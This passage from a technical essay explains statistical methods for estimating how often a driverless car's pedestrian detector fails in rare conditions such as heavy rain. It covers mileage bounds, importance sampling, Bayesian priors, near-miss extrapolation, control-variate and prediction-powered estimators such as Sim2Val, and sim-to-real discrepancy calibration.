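After each update, the developer has to decide which old encounters still count. The strictest answer is none, since small changes to software can change its behaviour a great deal. But a developer who releases an update every two months would then need about 2,000 cars driving day and night to complete the 3 million hours before the next update.

Recordings partly solve this problem. A developer who has kept the raw sensor data can run the new detector on the old encounters and count its misses. This works for a detector because its output doesn't change what the camera has already recorded. It doesn't work if the update includes a new camera, or if the developer used the same recordings to train or select the new version. Betschinske and colleagues discuss a related idea, using recordings from older vehicles to test new braking software. The tester would have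 to show that the old and new vehicles' recordings are equivalent for this purpose, and there is no established way to do that yet.

Statisticians have also developed methods that carry evidence over from an old version to a new one, and Salako and Muhammad cite one that assumes the update is an improvement. It is risky to assume that an updated learned detector has improved in any particular condition. The Oxford racing team's retrained cone detector, for example, improved overall but got worse in snow.

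### The mileage argument, then and now

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied these formulas to whole vehicles. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. The table shows the paper's results for this claim and two harder ones, all with 95% confidence.

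| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

At that time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, including simulation.

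Ten years later, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from 220.6 million at the end of March. At that pace, the fleet would have passed 275 million within about a week. It has more than enough miles for every claim about injuries and crashes in the table. The death rate is harder to establish, because the figure of 275 million applies only if nobody dies, and Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries. Its percentages imply about three crashes involving death or serious injury, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. The exact 95% interval around three events runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so chance does not explain the difference. But the fleet would have to keep driving at its current pace for about another 40 years to measure the death rate to within 20%.

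Kalra and Paddock's conclusion is therefore out of date for injuries and crashes on the roads where Waymo operates, but it still holds for rare conditions. At an average of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's cars have driven for about 11 million hours, well above the 3 million in the invented example. But they drove 89% of those miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, which all have long dry seasons. If it rained heavily during 0.05% of their hours instead of 0.5%, they had about 11,000 encounters in heavy rain, which is too few even before allowing for correlation or updates.

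Such a total can hide a rare failure. In April 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, the company recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software could let them slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. By then the fleet had driven more than 220 million miles. The recall followed severe weather in San Antonio, where one car had entered a flooded road. Waymo responded with an interim software update and tighter weather restrictions. The restrictions should make the service safer, but its cars will also collect less evidence about bad weather. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the related criticism that aggregate safety figures can make unusual cases seem less important.

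### Testing rare conditions more often

In simulation, a tester doesn't have to wait for rain. Importance sampling runs rare conditions far more often than they occur and then reduces the weight of each result to compensate. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) applies it to automated driving. In simple notation, the estimate from *N* runs is

failure rate ≈ (1/N) × Σ I(x) × w(x), where w(x) = f(x) / g(x)

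Here *x* stands for the conditions of one run, and I(x) is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of those conditions in real operation is f(x), and their probability in the test is g(x).

Suppose downpours have a probability of 0.001, the detector fails in 2% of them, and it never fails in other weather. The true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.02, or 2 in 100,000. In 100,000 ordinary runs, the tester would simulate about 100 downpours and see about two failures. With so few failures expected, the count could easily be zero or five.

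If the tester instead puts half the runs in downpours, 50,000 downpours yield about 1,000 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so together they count as two failures, and the estimate is again 2 in 100,000. But its standard error is about 3% of the estimate, compared with about 70% for the ordinary runs. Ordinary sampling would need about 50 million runs to get the standard error that low. It takes about 1/(p × δ²) runs to estimate a small probability *p* with a relative error of δ. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives the example of a probability of 0.001 and an error of 1%, which takes 10 million runs.

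Importance sampling is less efficient when the tester guesses wrong about where failures occur. In the example, the 50,000 runs in other weather have a weight of about 2 each. A single failure among them, perhaps caused by a low sun, would count as much as 1,000 failures in downpours and double the estimate. If the tester left out low sun, the estimate would omit those failures without any warning. An ideal choice of test conditions would remove the random error entirely, but the tester would already have to know the quantity being estimated to make that choice. In practice, testers start with a guess or use an adaptive search to move later runs towards failures.

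The weights also depend on f(x), the assumed frequency of each condition. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) defines its failure probability under a stated distribution of traffic conditions, so the result applies only to that distribution. If downpours are twice as common as the tester assumed, the failure rate in the example doubles.

A more serious problem is that the weights correct for how often the tester simulates a downpour, but not for errors in the simulated downpour itself. Suppose the simulator leaves out water on the windscreen, so the detector fails in 2% of simulated downpours but 4% of real ones. The true failure rate is then 4 in 100,000, but the simulation still gives 2 in 100,000, however many runs the tester adds. To find the error, the tester has to compare the simulated 2% with results from real downpours. About 400 independent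 encounters give an 80% chance of detecting that the real rate is higher. Control variates, which combine a few field results with many simulated ones, also need real encounters.

Importance sampling could in principle apply to field trials too. Testers would choose routes and weather to provoke failures, then weight the results to correct for that choice. Betschinske and colleagues found no published study that had done this. Calculating the weights requires knowing how often each combination of conditions occurs in normal driving. In simulation, the tester chooses the conditions and can list them, but a real route combines so many features of road, traffic and weather that these frequencies are hard to estimate.

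### Adding prior knowledge

Developers already know something about a detector's miss rate before they test it, from earlier versions, laboratory results and simulations. Bayesian statistics expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability for each possible miss rate, and updates it with the test results. The result is a direct statement such as "the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% probability".

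When a test has few or no failures, the choice of prior strongly affects the result. With a flat prior, which treats all miss rates as equally plausible, a tester again needs almost exactly 30,000 encounters without a miss. With Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice that gives more weight to rates near zero, the tester needs only about 19,000. Statisticians regard both priors as nearly neutral, yet choosing Jeffreys' could save a tester about a third of the work. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted method for including other knowledge.

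Zhao and colleagues use a more cautious approach, conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor doesn't have to specify a whole prior, only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. When no failures occur, this prior puts 90% of the probability at the goal itself and 10% just above the rate *p* that the assessor wants to rule out. If θ is the prior confidence and *c* the confidence required at the end, the number of failure-free miles or encounters follows from Bayes' theorem:

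n ≈ ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − ε)

For the claim that driverless cars cause no more deaths than human drivers, Zhao and colleagues set the goal at 100 times better than human drivers. The required distance falls from 275 million miles to 69 million if the prior confidence that the cars meet this goal is 90%, but rises to 476 million if it is 10%. For the detector in heavy rain, a goal of one miss in a million would require about 7,500 encounters at 90% prior confidence and 52,000 at 10%.

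The saving depends on having a good reason for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues have in mind a car whose learned parts have a simple backup that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as a system that brings the car to a safe stop. A pedestrian detector in heavy rain may have no such backup. If the 90% comes from a simulator whose rain is too mild, that error carries over into the conclusion, and the tester has less field data to reveal it. In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the researchers who reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem in this way defends the approach as more realistic than considering only mileage, but also says that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

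Knowledge of the car's design can reduce testing in a similar way. If a car has both a camera and a lidar, and a pedestrian is in danger only when both miss, miss rates of 1% each give a joint rate of 1 in 10,000. The tester could then show 1% for each sensor with about 300 encounters, instead of the 30,000 needed to test the joint rate directly. But this calculation holds only if the sensors fail independently, and heavy rain disturbs both at once. With a correlation of 0.1 between their misses, the joint rate is about 11 in 10,000.

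### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, and engineers can use extreme-value theory to estimate how often crashes happen from near-miss data. Engineers often measure a near miss by its time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their speed and direction. Thresholds on this measure identify near misses but, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) notes, don't show how likely a crash is. To estimate that likelihood, the analyst has to model how quickly near misses become rarer as they get more severe.

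*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes a common procedure. The analyst keeps only the encounters in which the time to collision fell below a threshold *u*, fits a curve to how far below it they fell, and extends the curve to zero, where a crash occurs. The curve is the generalised Pareto distribution, which gives the probability that an encounter falls below the threshold by more than *y* seconds:

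(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes the typical size of these values, and the shape ξ describes how fast the tail shrinks. In an invented example with a threshold of 1.5 seconds and a scale of 0.3 seconds, a crash corresponds to *y* = 1.5. The table shows the predicted number of crashes for four values of ξ.

| Shape ξ | Crashes per 1,000 near misses |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1 |
| 0 (the exponential limit) | 7 |
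| 0.1 | 17 |

With 100 recorded near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so it would be hard to distinguish neighbouring rows using the data. The method produces an estimate from a record without crashes, but the estimate depends on a part of the curve with no observations.

*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) tested such a model on near misses in sensor data from Waymo cars. The model predicted too many near misses at severe thresholds and too few at milder ones, and some observed counts fell outside its 95% intervals. Overestimating severe cases is the safer error, but the error could be larger for crashes, which are more severe than any near miss in the data.

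A deeper weakness of the method, when applied to a detector, is that it assumes crashes are extreme cases of the same process that produces near misses. This is plausible for late braking, because the later the detector reports a pedestrian, the later the car brakes, until the delay is long enough to cause a collision. But if the detector never reports the pedestrian, the car doesn't brake at all. Even a thousand encounters in which the detector reported the pedestrian in time, or nearly so, give no information about how often this happens.

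A more suitable measure for rain tests would be the distance at which the detector first reports a pedestrian, minus the distance the car needs to stop. If the car needs 31 metres to stop on a wet road and the detector first reports the pedestrian at 35 metres, the margin is 4 metres. The analyst could fit a curve to the smallest margins and extend it to zero to estimate how often detection comes too late. The curve leaves out pedestrians the detector never reports, because they have no first-detection distance. Such misses may not be rare, since no threshold could recover some of the objects in Taylor and colleagues' still images. The tester has to count them separately, and if none appears, the upper limit on their frequency is again 3/n.

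## Combining both sources to estimate a failure rate

A limit such as 3/n uses only the real encounters, even if the tester also has thousands of simulated ones. Pooling the two gives a wrong answer that looks precise. In the earlier example with a true miss rate of 5% and a simulated one of 2%, a tester with 20 real and 10,000 simulated encounters would expect one real miss and 200 simulated ones. The pooled miss rate is 201 / 10,020, or 2.0%, with a 95% interval from about 1.7% to 2.3%, well below the true 5%. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, warn of the same error when researchers treat a model's predictions as measurements.

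A better method keeps the real average as the basis and uses the simulator, along with some paired tests, to correct it for luck.

### The control-variate estimator

A control variate is a cheap measurement that is correlated with a costly one and whose average is easy to determine. Suppose a tester has 400 paired encounters. The detector misses 24 pedestrians in the field (6%) and 12 in simulation (3%). The tester then simulates another 10,000 encounters of the same kind, and the detector misses 200 (2%). By the simulator's measure, the 400 paired encounters were harder than usual, so the real figure of 6% is probably too high as well. The corrected estimate is

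average over the extra simulated runs + average real-minus-simulated difference on the pairs = 2% + (6% − 3%) = 5%

The simulator's average error cancels out. If the simulator overstated the miss rate by one percentage point everywhere, both simulated averages would rise by one point and the estimate would still be 5%.

The best size for the correction depends on how closely the simulated results follow the real ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, a method developed mainly at the chipmaker NVIDIA, write the estimator with an adjustable weight β:

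estimate = (1/n) × Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) × Σ βG′ⱼ

Here *n* is the number of pairs, Fᵢ is the real result of pair *i* and Gᵢ is its simulated result. The tester also has *k* extra simulated runs with results G′ⱼ. When estimating a miss rate, each result is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With β = 0 the estimate is the average of the real results, and with β = 1 it is the calculation above.

For a fixed β, the variance of the estimate is

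(1/n) × [Var(F) − 2β × Cov(F,G) + β² × Var(G)] + (1/k) × β² × Var(G)

Var(F) and Var(G) measure how much the real and simulated results vary between encounters, and the covariance Cov(F,G) measures how much they vary together. Raising β from zero first lowers the variance, through the covariance term, and then raises it again, through the β² terms. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value:

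β = k/(k+n) × Cov(F,G) / Var(G)

Inserting this value gives the variance formula

variance = (1/n) × (1 − k/(k+n) × ρ²) × Var(F)

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results, Cov(F,G) / √(Var(F) × Var(G)). The real average alone has a variance of Var(F)/n, so the bracket is the share that remains after the correction.

In the example, suppose that 10 of the 12 simulated misses are also real misses. Then ρ² is about 0.33, the best β is about 0.77, and the estimate becomes 5.2%. The standard error falls from 1.2 to 1.0 percentage points, so the 400 pairs give the same precision as about 580 real encounters without simulation.

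Under this formula, a simulator's usefulness depends on whether it fails in the same encounters as the real system, even if their miss rates are equal. The earlier paired test had equal miss rates but no shared misses, so ρ² is only 0.01 and the simulator is nearly useless. If eight of the ten misses had coincided, ρ² would be 0.60.

As *k* grows, k/(k+n) approaches 1 and the variance approaches (1 − ρ²) × Var(F)/n. Only more pairs or a higher correlation can reduce it further. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, object that existing methods therefore fail to exploit how easily testers can generate more simulated data. They instead have the tester use simulators to predict whether the next real result will be above or below the running average, and give that test more weight when confidence in the prediction is high. The simulators only have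 to predict a direction, but the weights can bias the estimate. The method beats the plain average only when it reduces the variance by more than the square of that bias.

The correlation also determines how to divide a budget. If a real test costs c_F and a simulated run costs c_G, the formulas that Luo and colleagues derive give the best number of simulated runs per pair, including the one in the pair itself, as

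(n+k)/n = √(c_F / c_G) × √(ρ² / (1 − ρ²))

The tester should spend a smaller share of the budget on simulation when the simulator is poor. For example, if a real test costs 1,000 times as much as a simulated one, the tester should simulate about 65 runs per pair when ρ² is 0.81, but only about 18 when it is 0.25.

### The same correction under another name

Statisticians use this correction under the name prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, consider a researcher with a few expensive measurements and a great many predictions from a machine-learning model. The researcher averages the predictions over the large set and subtracts the "rectifier", the average of prediction minus measurement over the small set. With simulated results in place of predictions, this is the estimator above with β = 1. Its 95% interval is

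estimate ± 1.96 × √( Var(G − F)/n + Var(G)/k )

With β fixed at 1, a poor simulator can make the estimate less precise than the real average alone. If F and G have equal variance and *k* is very large, the estimate's variance is 2(1 − ρ) × Var(F)/n, which is larger than the variance of the real average whenever ρ is below 0.5. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) therefore adds a weight λ, which serves the same purpose as β and shrinks towards zero when the predictions are uninformative.

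Their claim that the result always improves on using the measurements alone holds only for large samples, as *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows. The tester has to estimate β from the same few pairs, and a poor estimate adds error. For bell-shaped data and unlimited extra runs, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n−2), which is 0.24 for 20 pairs and 0.10 for 100. Using the same pairs to choose β and calculate the interval also tends to make the interval too narrow. The usual solution is to choose β on one half of the pairs, apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the two estimates.

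According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), if both the prediction and the true outcome are yes-or-no results, no asymptotically unbiased estimator can reduce the variance below the share 1 − ρ². The weighted correction already reaches this bound, so to reduce the variance further, the tester needs more information from the simulator than a single "missed" or "detected".

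### What Sim2Val achieved

Luo and colleagues tested the estimator on logs of real drives by an automated car. A neural simulator rebuilt each recorded scene, replayed the first two seconds and then let the driving software control the car for eight more. They compared the distance to the nearest other road user and the average deviation from the lane centre on the road and in the simulator. The table gives the variance of each estimated average.

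| Situation and quantity | Pairs | Extra runs | Variance, real data only | Variance, both sources | Stated reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections, closest distance | 138 | 781 | 1.0374 | 0.1776 | 82.9% |
| Curvy roads, closest distance | 75 | 423 | 1.4205 | 0.4335 | 69.5% |
| Intersections, lane centring | 138 | 781 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 | 81.7% |
| Curvy roads, lane centring | 75 | 423 | 0.0038 | 0.0003 | 74.3% |

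The last row contains an error, because its two variances imply a reduction of about 92%, while the stated reduction is 74.3%. By the variance formula, 75 pairs and 423 extra runs can reduce the variance by at most 85%, even with a perfect simulator. The stated 74.3% is therefore more plausible than the printed variance of 0.0003.

The largest variance reduction was 82.9%, for closest distance at intersections. The variance of an average over real events is proportional to 1/n, so a tester without a simulator would need 807 real events to match the precision achieved with the 138 pairs. The correlation was 0.995. If it were 1, the maximum, each of the 781 extra runs would count as a real event, and the estimate would be as precise as one from 919 real events.

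The closest distance was probably easy to simulate. It varied between events because some intersections are crowded and others are nearly empty, and the table implies a standard deviation of about 12 metres (assuming the figures are in metres). A simulator rebuilt from the log starts with the other vehicles in the right places, so it can reproduce most of this variation. Even at a correlation of 0.995, its typical error for a single event is about 1.2 metres after the best linear adjustment. That is accurate enough to estimate an average distance of about 10 metres, but not to tell a collision from a near miss. Luo and colleagues say that measuring tail metrics (the rare extreme outcomes) is critical for validation but "not the focus of this work".

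The correlation was lower in the tests on nuPlan, a collection of driving scenarios, where both sources were simulators. Other road users followed fixed paths in the simpler simulator and reacted to the car in the more complex one. The correlation was only about 0.43 for whether the time to collision fell below one second at an intersection. At that level, unlimited runs of the simpler simulator could reduce the variance by no more than about 18%. The comparison involved no real sensors, so a yes-or-no safety result in real rain may well be harder to reproduce.

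To raise a low correlation, the group trained a small neural network, called a metric correlator function, to predict the result of the expensive test from all the cheap-test results and a description of the scene. The prediction then replaces G in the estimator. With 565 pairs and 1,320 extra runs at intersections, the plain correction reduced the variance by up to 22% and the learned one by up to 35%.

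The third test used a four-legged robot. In 200 two-second real runs, the group measured how far the robot's velocity strayed from the commanded one, and compared this with a simulation of the same command. The correlation was 0.07, almost exactly Mani and colleagues' break-even point for 200 pairs. Even with 400 extra simulated runs, the variance fell by only 0.3%. Training the mapping on 50 of the pairs raised the correlation to 0.62 but left only 150 pairs for the estimate, and the total reduction in variance was about 6%. The mapping also takes the commanded velocity as an input, so some of the higher correlation may come from the command rather than the simulator.

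Luo and colleagues say that matching their best result on this robot without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests. That seems wrong, since matching a 6% reduction in variance takes only about 6% more tests, or 213 instead of 200. The 38% appears to come from comparing 200 tests with the 145 pairs that their formula requires, without counting the 50 pairs used for training.

### Why rare failures limit the gain

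For yes-or-no failures, two properties of the simulator determine the correlation. Its recall is the share of real failures that it reproduces, and its precision is the share of its failures that are also real. Let *p* be the real failure rate and *q* the simulated one. The probability that both fail is recall × *p*, so

ρ² = (recall × p − p × q)² / [ p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) ]

When both rates are small, p × q is negligible next to recall × p, and 1 − p and 1 − q are nearly 1. What remains is recall² × p/q. Precision is recall × p/q, so

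ρ² ≈ recall × precision

Iyanda and Arief (2026), in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*, prove this result for power cuts. A classifier that takes little compute predicts overloads from weather and load forecasts, and a grid simulator that takes much more determines whether the overload occurs. The mathematics is the same for a detector, with the driving simulator in place of the classifier and the field test in place of the grid simulator.

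Suppose a detector misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, and the tester wants to estimate this rate with a standard error of 20% of its value. Without a simulator, this takes about 25,000 real encounters. The table shows how many pairs the tester needs with different simulators, assuming unlimited extra runs.

| Simulated misses | Recall | Precision | ρ² | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 2,400 |
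| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 18,800 |
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 10% | 0.10 | 22,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 8% | 0.06 | 23,400 |

A simulator with the correct miss rate that reproduces half of the real misses reduces the variance by at most a quarter. A second simulator, in which the detector misses 1 in 100 pedestrians, including 80% of those it misses in the field, reduces it by about 6%. More than nine out of ten of the second simulator's misses don't occur in the field, and the noise they add to the simulated average cancels most of the benefit. A developer might well call this simulator accurate because it agrees with the field test in 99% of encounters, but almost all of that agreement comes from pedestrians the detector sees in both.

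Even a perfect simulator can have a ρ² of only 0.25. Suppose that in 0.2% of encounters the detector misses the pedestrian half the time, depending on where individual raindrops are, and that it never misses anyone otherwise. Its overall miss rate is 1 in 1,000. The simulator models the rain perfectly but draws its own random drops, so the simulated detector also misses the pedestrian in half of these marginal encounters, but independently of the real misses. The simulator's recall and precision are therefore both 50%.

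Here the tester can improve the result with little extra effort by simulating each encounter several times and using the share of misses instead of a single yes-or-no result. Ten repeats raise ρ² from 0.25 to about 0.45, and an unlimited number would raise it to 0.50. Iyanda and Arief prove that no prediction based on the same known conditions can exceed a limit of this kind, because the rest of the variation is chance. Luo and colleagues ran each scenario only once and suggest repeated runs as future work.

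### When the pairs contain few failures

The tester needs real failures to find out whether the simulator reproduces them. If the miss rate is 1 in 1,000, a set of 138 pairs has an 87% chance of containing no real miss. When it contains none, every F is zero, so Var(F) and Cov(F,G) are both zero and the formula for the correlation becomes 0/0. The estimated β is also zero, and the method gives a miss rate of exactly zero with an interval of zero width.

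Fixing β at 1 does not help, because the estimated miss rate can then be negative. Suppose the detector misses none of the 138 pedestrians in the field trial, two of the same 138 in simulation (1.4%), and 1% in the extra simulation runs. The estimate is 1% + (0 − 1.4%), or −0.4%. The tester has to go back to the upper limit for a test without failures, which is 3/138, or 2.2%, regardless of the number of simulations. Getting a smaller upper limit would require an assumption about how the simulator's misses relate to the real ones, and the tester cannot check that assumption with these pairs.

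A few failures are not enough either. In Iyanda and Arief's simulations, when a sample had about two power cuts, β was so unreliable that the correction could increase the variance, and the 95% intervals contained the true value too rarely. With about 20 power cuts, the intervals contained it nearly as often as they should. At a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, observing 20 misses takes about 20,000 real encounters. By then the real data alone give a relative standard error of 22%, and a simulator with ρ² = 0.25 lowers it only to 19%.

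### Measuring a margin instead of a miss

Because failures are scarce, one option is to measure each encounter's safety margin, such as the detection distance minus the stopping distance. Every encounter in which the detector reports the pedestrian then has a measured margin, and a hundred pairs are enough for a reasonable estimate of the correlation.

The disadvantage is that this estimates the average margin, not the failure rate. Suppose the margin averages 20 metres over 100 pairs, with a standard deviation of 8 metres. A simulator with a correlation of 0.9 and unlimited extra runs reduces the standard error of the average from 0.8 to 0.35 metres. If the margins follow a bell curve and the standard deviation is known exactly, about 0.6% of them are below zero, and the 95% interval for this rate narrows from 0.4–1.1% to 0.5–0.8%. But a curve with heavier tails and the same average and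 standard deviation (a *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom) puts 1.1% of margins below zero. The extra runs make the average more precise, but they don't establish which curve is right. The estimate also leaves out pedestrians the detector never reports.

A high correlation across ordinary encounters also may not hold for extreme ones. Iyanda and Arief calculated the effect for two quantities that follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.98. The tester uses a high value of the quantity that is easier to measure as a warning that the harder one is high too. This warning removes 54% of the variance for events with a probability of 1 in 1,000, but only 38% for events with a probability of 1 in a million, and the benefit shrinks towards zero for still rarer events. Real margins may not follow bell curves, so these percentages don't apply directly to a detector, but they show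 why Luo and colleagues' correlation of 0.995 can't be assumed to hold for collisions.

### Separate corrections for light and heavy rain

A single correction works poorly if the simulator's error depends on the rain. Suppose the simulated miss rate is one percentage point too low in light rain and ten points too low in downpours. If the pairs happen to include too many downpours, the average correction will be too large. The tester can avoid this by grouping encounters by rain rate (stratifying) and estimating each group's miss rate with its own pairs and β. The earlier weighted sum over conditions then combines these estimates into an overall miss rate.

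*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) tests this idea on artificial data with two equally large groups. Stratifying gave no advantage over a single weighted correction when the predictions had the same bias and noise in both groups, but it gave clearly narrower intervals when either differed. In *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026), stratifying reduced the variance by about 20% in two real applications involving documents. Most of the benefit came from correcting each group's bias separately, and calculating an optimal number of measurements for each group added little.

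Rain is a promising variable for such groups, because simulators often model light rain better than downpours. But each group needs its own pairs. Dividing 138 pairs among five rain groups leaves about 28 in each, and by Mani and colleagues' rule, the correlation in a group must then exceed about 0.2 before the correction helps. The problem is worse for misses, since each group also needs real misses. A tester with few pairs should probably use only two or three groups.

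The tester can also let software choose the groups. *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) divides the data automatically and calculates a correction for each part. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) uses predictions only in the region where they are informative. For a detector, that could mean using the simulator for rain up to 20 mm/h and only real encounters above that. Inaccurate simulations of heavier rain would then not affect the estimate, but the tester would still have too few real encounters in those conditions.

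### What a learned mapping costs

A learned mapping, like the one in Sim2Val, can combine many of the simulator's outputs, such as the detector's confidence, the distance to the pedestrian and the rain rate. It may identify encounters that are likely to fail even if the simulated detector barely succeeds. But pairs used to train the mapping can't also be used for the estimate. Song and colleagues call this "double-dipping" and show that it makes intervals too narrow, because the mapping fits its own training data better than new data.

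Training therefore pays only if the correlation rises enough to compensate for the lost pairs. Luo and colleagues give a condition for this, but it compares only the correlation terms and leaves out the factor 1/n. With n_est pairs left for the estimate and a new correlation ρ_new, the full condition is

(1/n_est) × (1 − k/(k+n_est) × ρ_new²) < (1/n) × (1 − k/(k+n) × ρ²)

Suppose a tester has 200 pairs and unlimited extra runs, and trains on 50 of the pairs, which raises ρ² from 0.25 to 0.36. This meets the published condition for an improvement, but the variance rises by about 14%. In one nuPlan test, where the group trained on 143 of 715 pairs, the learned mapping did worse than the plain correction until there were many more extra runs.

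Training the mapping on other data leaves every pair available for the estimate. In nuPlan, a mapping trained only on other kinds of traffic situation still improved the correlation. A developer could similarly train on sprinkler trials or on pairs from an earlier detector.

For rare failures, the choice of training data matters even more. Iyanda and Arief trained a classifier on 10,000 simulated days that over-represented hot weather and high demand. It removed 60 to 64% of the variance for power-cut probabilities from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in a million. When they trained the same kind on 10,000 ordinary days, it removed 34% at 1 in 1,000, 5% at 1 in 10,000 and nothing for rarer events, because it had seen too few extreme days. Because they designed the artificial grid so that observable weather and demand cause most overloads, these figures are probably optimistic for a detector whose misses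 depend on where a raindrop lands. But the principle should carry over, so the training pairs should come mainly from downpours and other difficult conditions, even if the detector will rarely meet them.

### Matching the pairs to the extra runs

The training data may come from any mixture of conditions, but the pairs and extra runs in the estimate must come from the same mixture. Otherwise the difference between their simulated averages reflects more than chance. Suppose the simulator reproduces every real result exactly, and the miss rate is 1% in dry weather and 20% in heavy rain. Heavy rain makes up 10% of the paired encounters, as it does in real operation, so the true miss rate is 2.9%. If the tester puts heavy rain in half of the extra runs, their average miss rate is 10.5%. With β = 1, the estimate is 10.5% + (2.9% − 2.9%) = 10.5%, more than three times the true rate.

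The tester knows how often each condition occurs in the extra runs, so they can easily correct that mistake by weighting the results, as in importance sampling. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) combines the two techniques for automated vehicles. Stratifying also corrects the mistake if the groups are narrow enough, since the pairs and extra runs then only have to match within each group.

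A biased selection of pairs is harder to correct. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real test data often over-represent interesting or dangerous scenes. Rain trials may have the opposite bias, if safety rules keep test cars off the road in the worst storms. The pairs then measure the simulator's error only in moderate rain, but the estimator applies the same correction to simulated downpours. If the simulator leaves out water on the windscreen, for example, the correction may be too small in the conditions where the detector misses the most pedestrians. Reweighting the pairs cannot fix this, because they include no results from the worst storms.

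## Locating the boundary and finding distinct failures

The storms that field trials leave out matter even more when a tester wants to locate the boundary of the failure envelope, because the boundary may lie in those storms. If it does, the tester has to estimate the sim-to-real gap in conditions where nobody has measured it. Simulation can also help the tester choose the next field test, either near the suspected boundary or where the detector might fail in a new way.

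### The simulator plus a discrepancy

Engineers usually correct a simulator with an equation that the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan published in 2001. As Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, explain, it has the form

field result = η × simulated result(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here *x* is the measured conditions, such as rain rate and distance. The symbol θ stands for simulator settings that nobody can measure directly, such as how much water stays on the windscreen. The factor η scales the simulated result, ε is random noise, and δ(x) is the discrepancy, the sim-to-real gap as a function of the conditions.

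In an invented example, pedestrians are 30 metres away and η is 1. The simulated miss rate is (1 + 0.2*R*) per cent, where *R* is the rain rate in mm/h, and the tester has field results at three rain rates.

| Rain rate (mm/h) | Simulated miss rate | Field miss rate | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 2.5% | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 3% | 4% | 1 point |
| 20 | 5% | 7% | 2 points |

The tester wants to know the rainfall rate at which the miss rate reaches 10%, but has no field results above 20 mm/h. The answer depends on how the discrepancy changes in heavier rain.

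| Assumption about the discrepancy | Miss rate above 20 mm/h | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| There is none | 1 + 0.2R | 45 mm/h |
| It stays at 2 points | 3 + 0.2R | 35 mm/h |
| It keeps growing as 0.1R | 1 + 0.3R | 30 mm/h |

The field results rule out 45 mm/h as it stands, since they show a discrepancy at every rain rate. They don't distinguish between 35 and 30, because both assumptions fit all three measurements. The boundary could also be much lower. Suppose the wipers keep the glass clear up to 22 mm/h but not above it, and this adds 3 percentage points to the miss rate. The rate would then jump from 7.6% to 10.6% at 22 mm/h, which would put the boundary there without changing the field results.

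Adding distance as a second condition turns the boundary into a curve. Suppose the real miss rate, in percent, is 1 + 0.01 × R × d, where *d* is the distance in metres. At 30 metres this gives 1 + 0.3R, as in the last row of the table. The 10% limit then lies at R = 900/d, which is 45 mm/h for a pedestrian at 20 metres and 18 mm/h for one at 50 metres.

### Two explanations for the same misses

A simulator with adjustable settings makes extrapolation harder. Suppose the simulated miss rate is 1 + θR and the tester can change θ. The model fits the field results perfectly with θ at 0.3 and no discrepancy, and equally well with θ at 0.2 and a discrepancy of 0.1R. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem because the data don't determine which combination is right.

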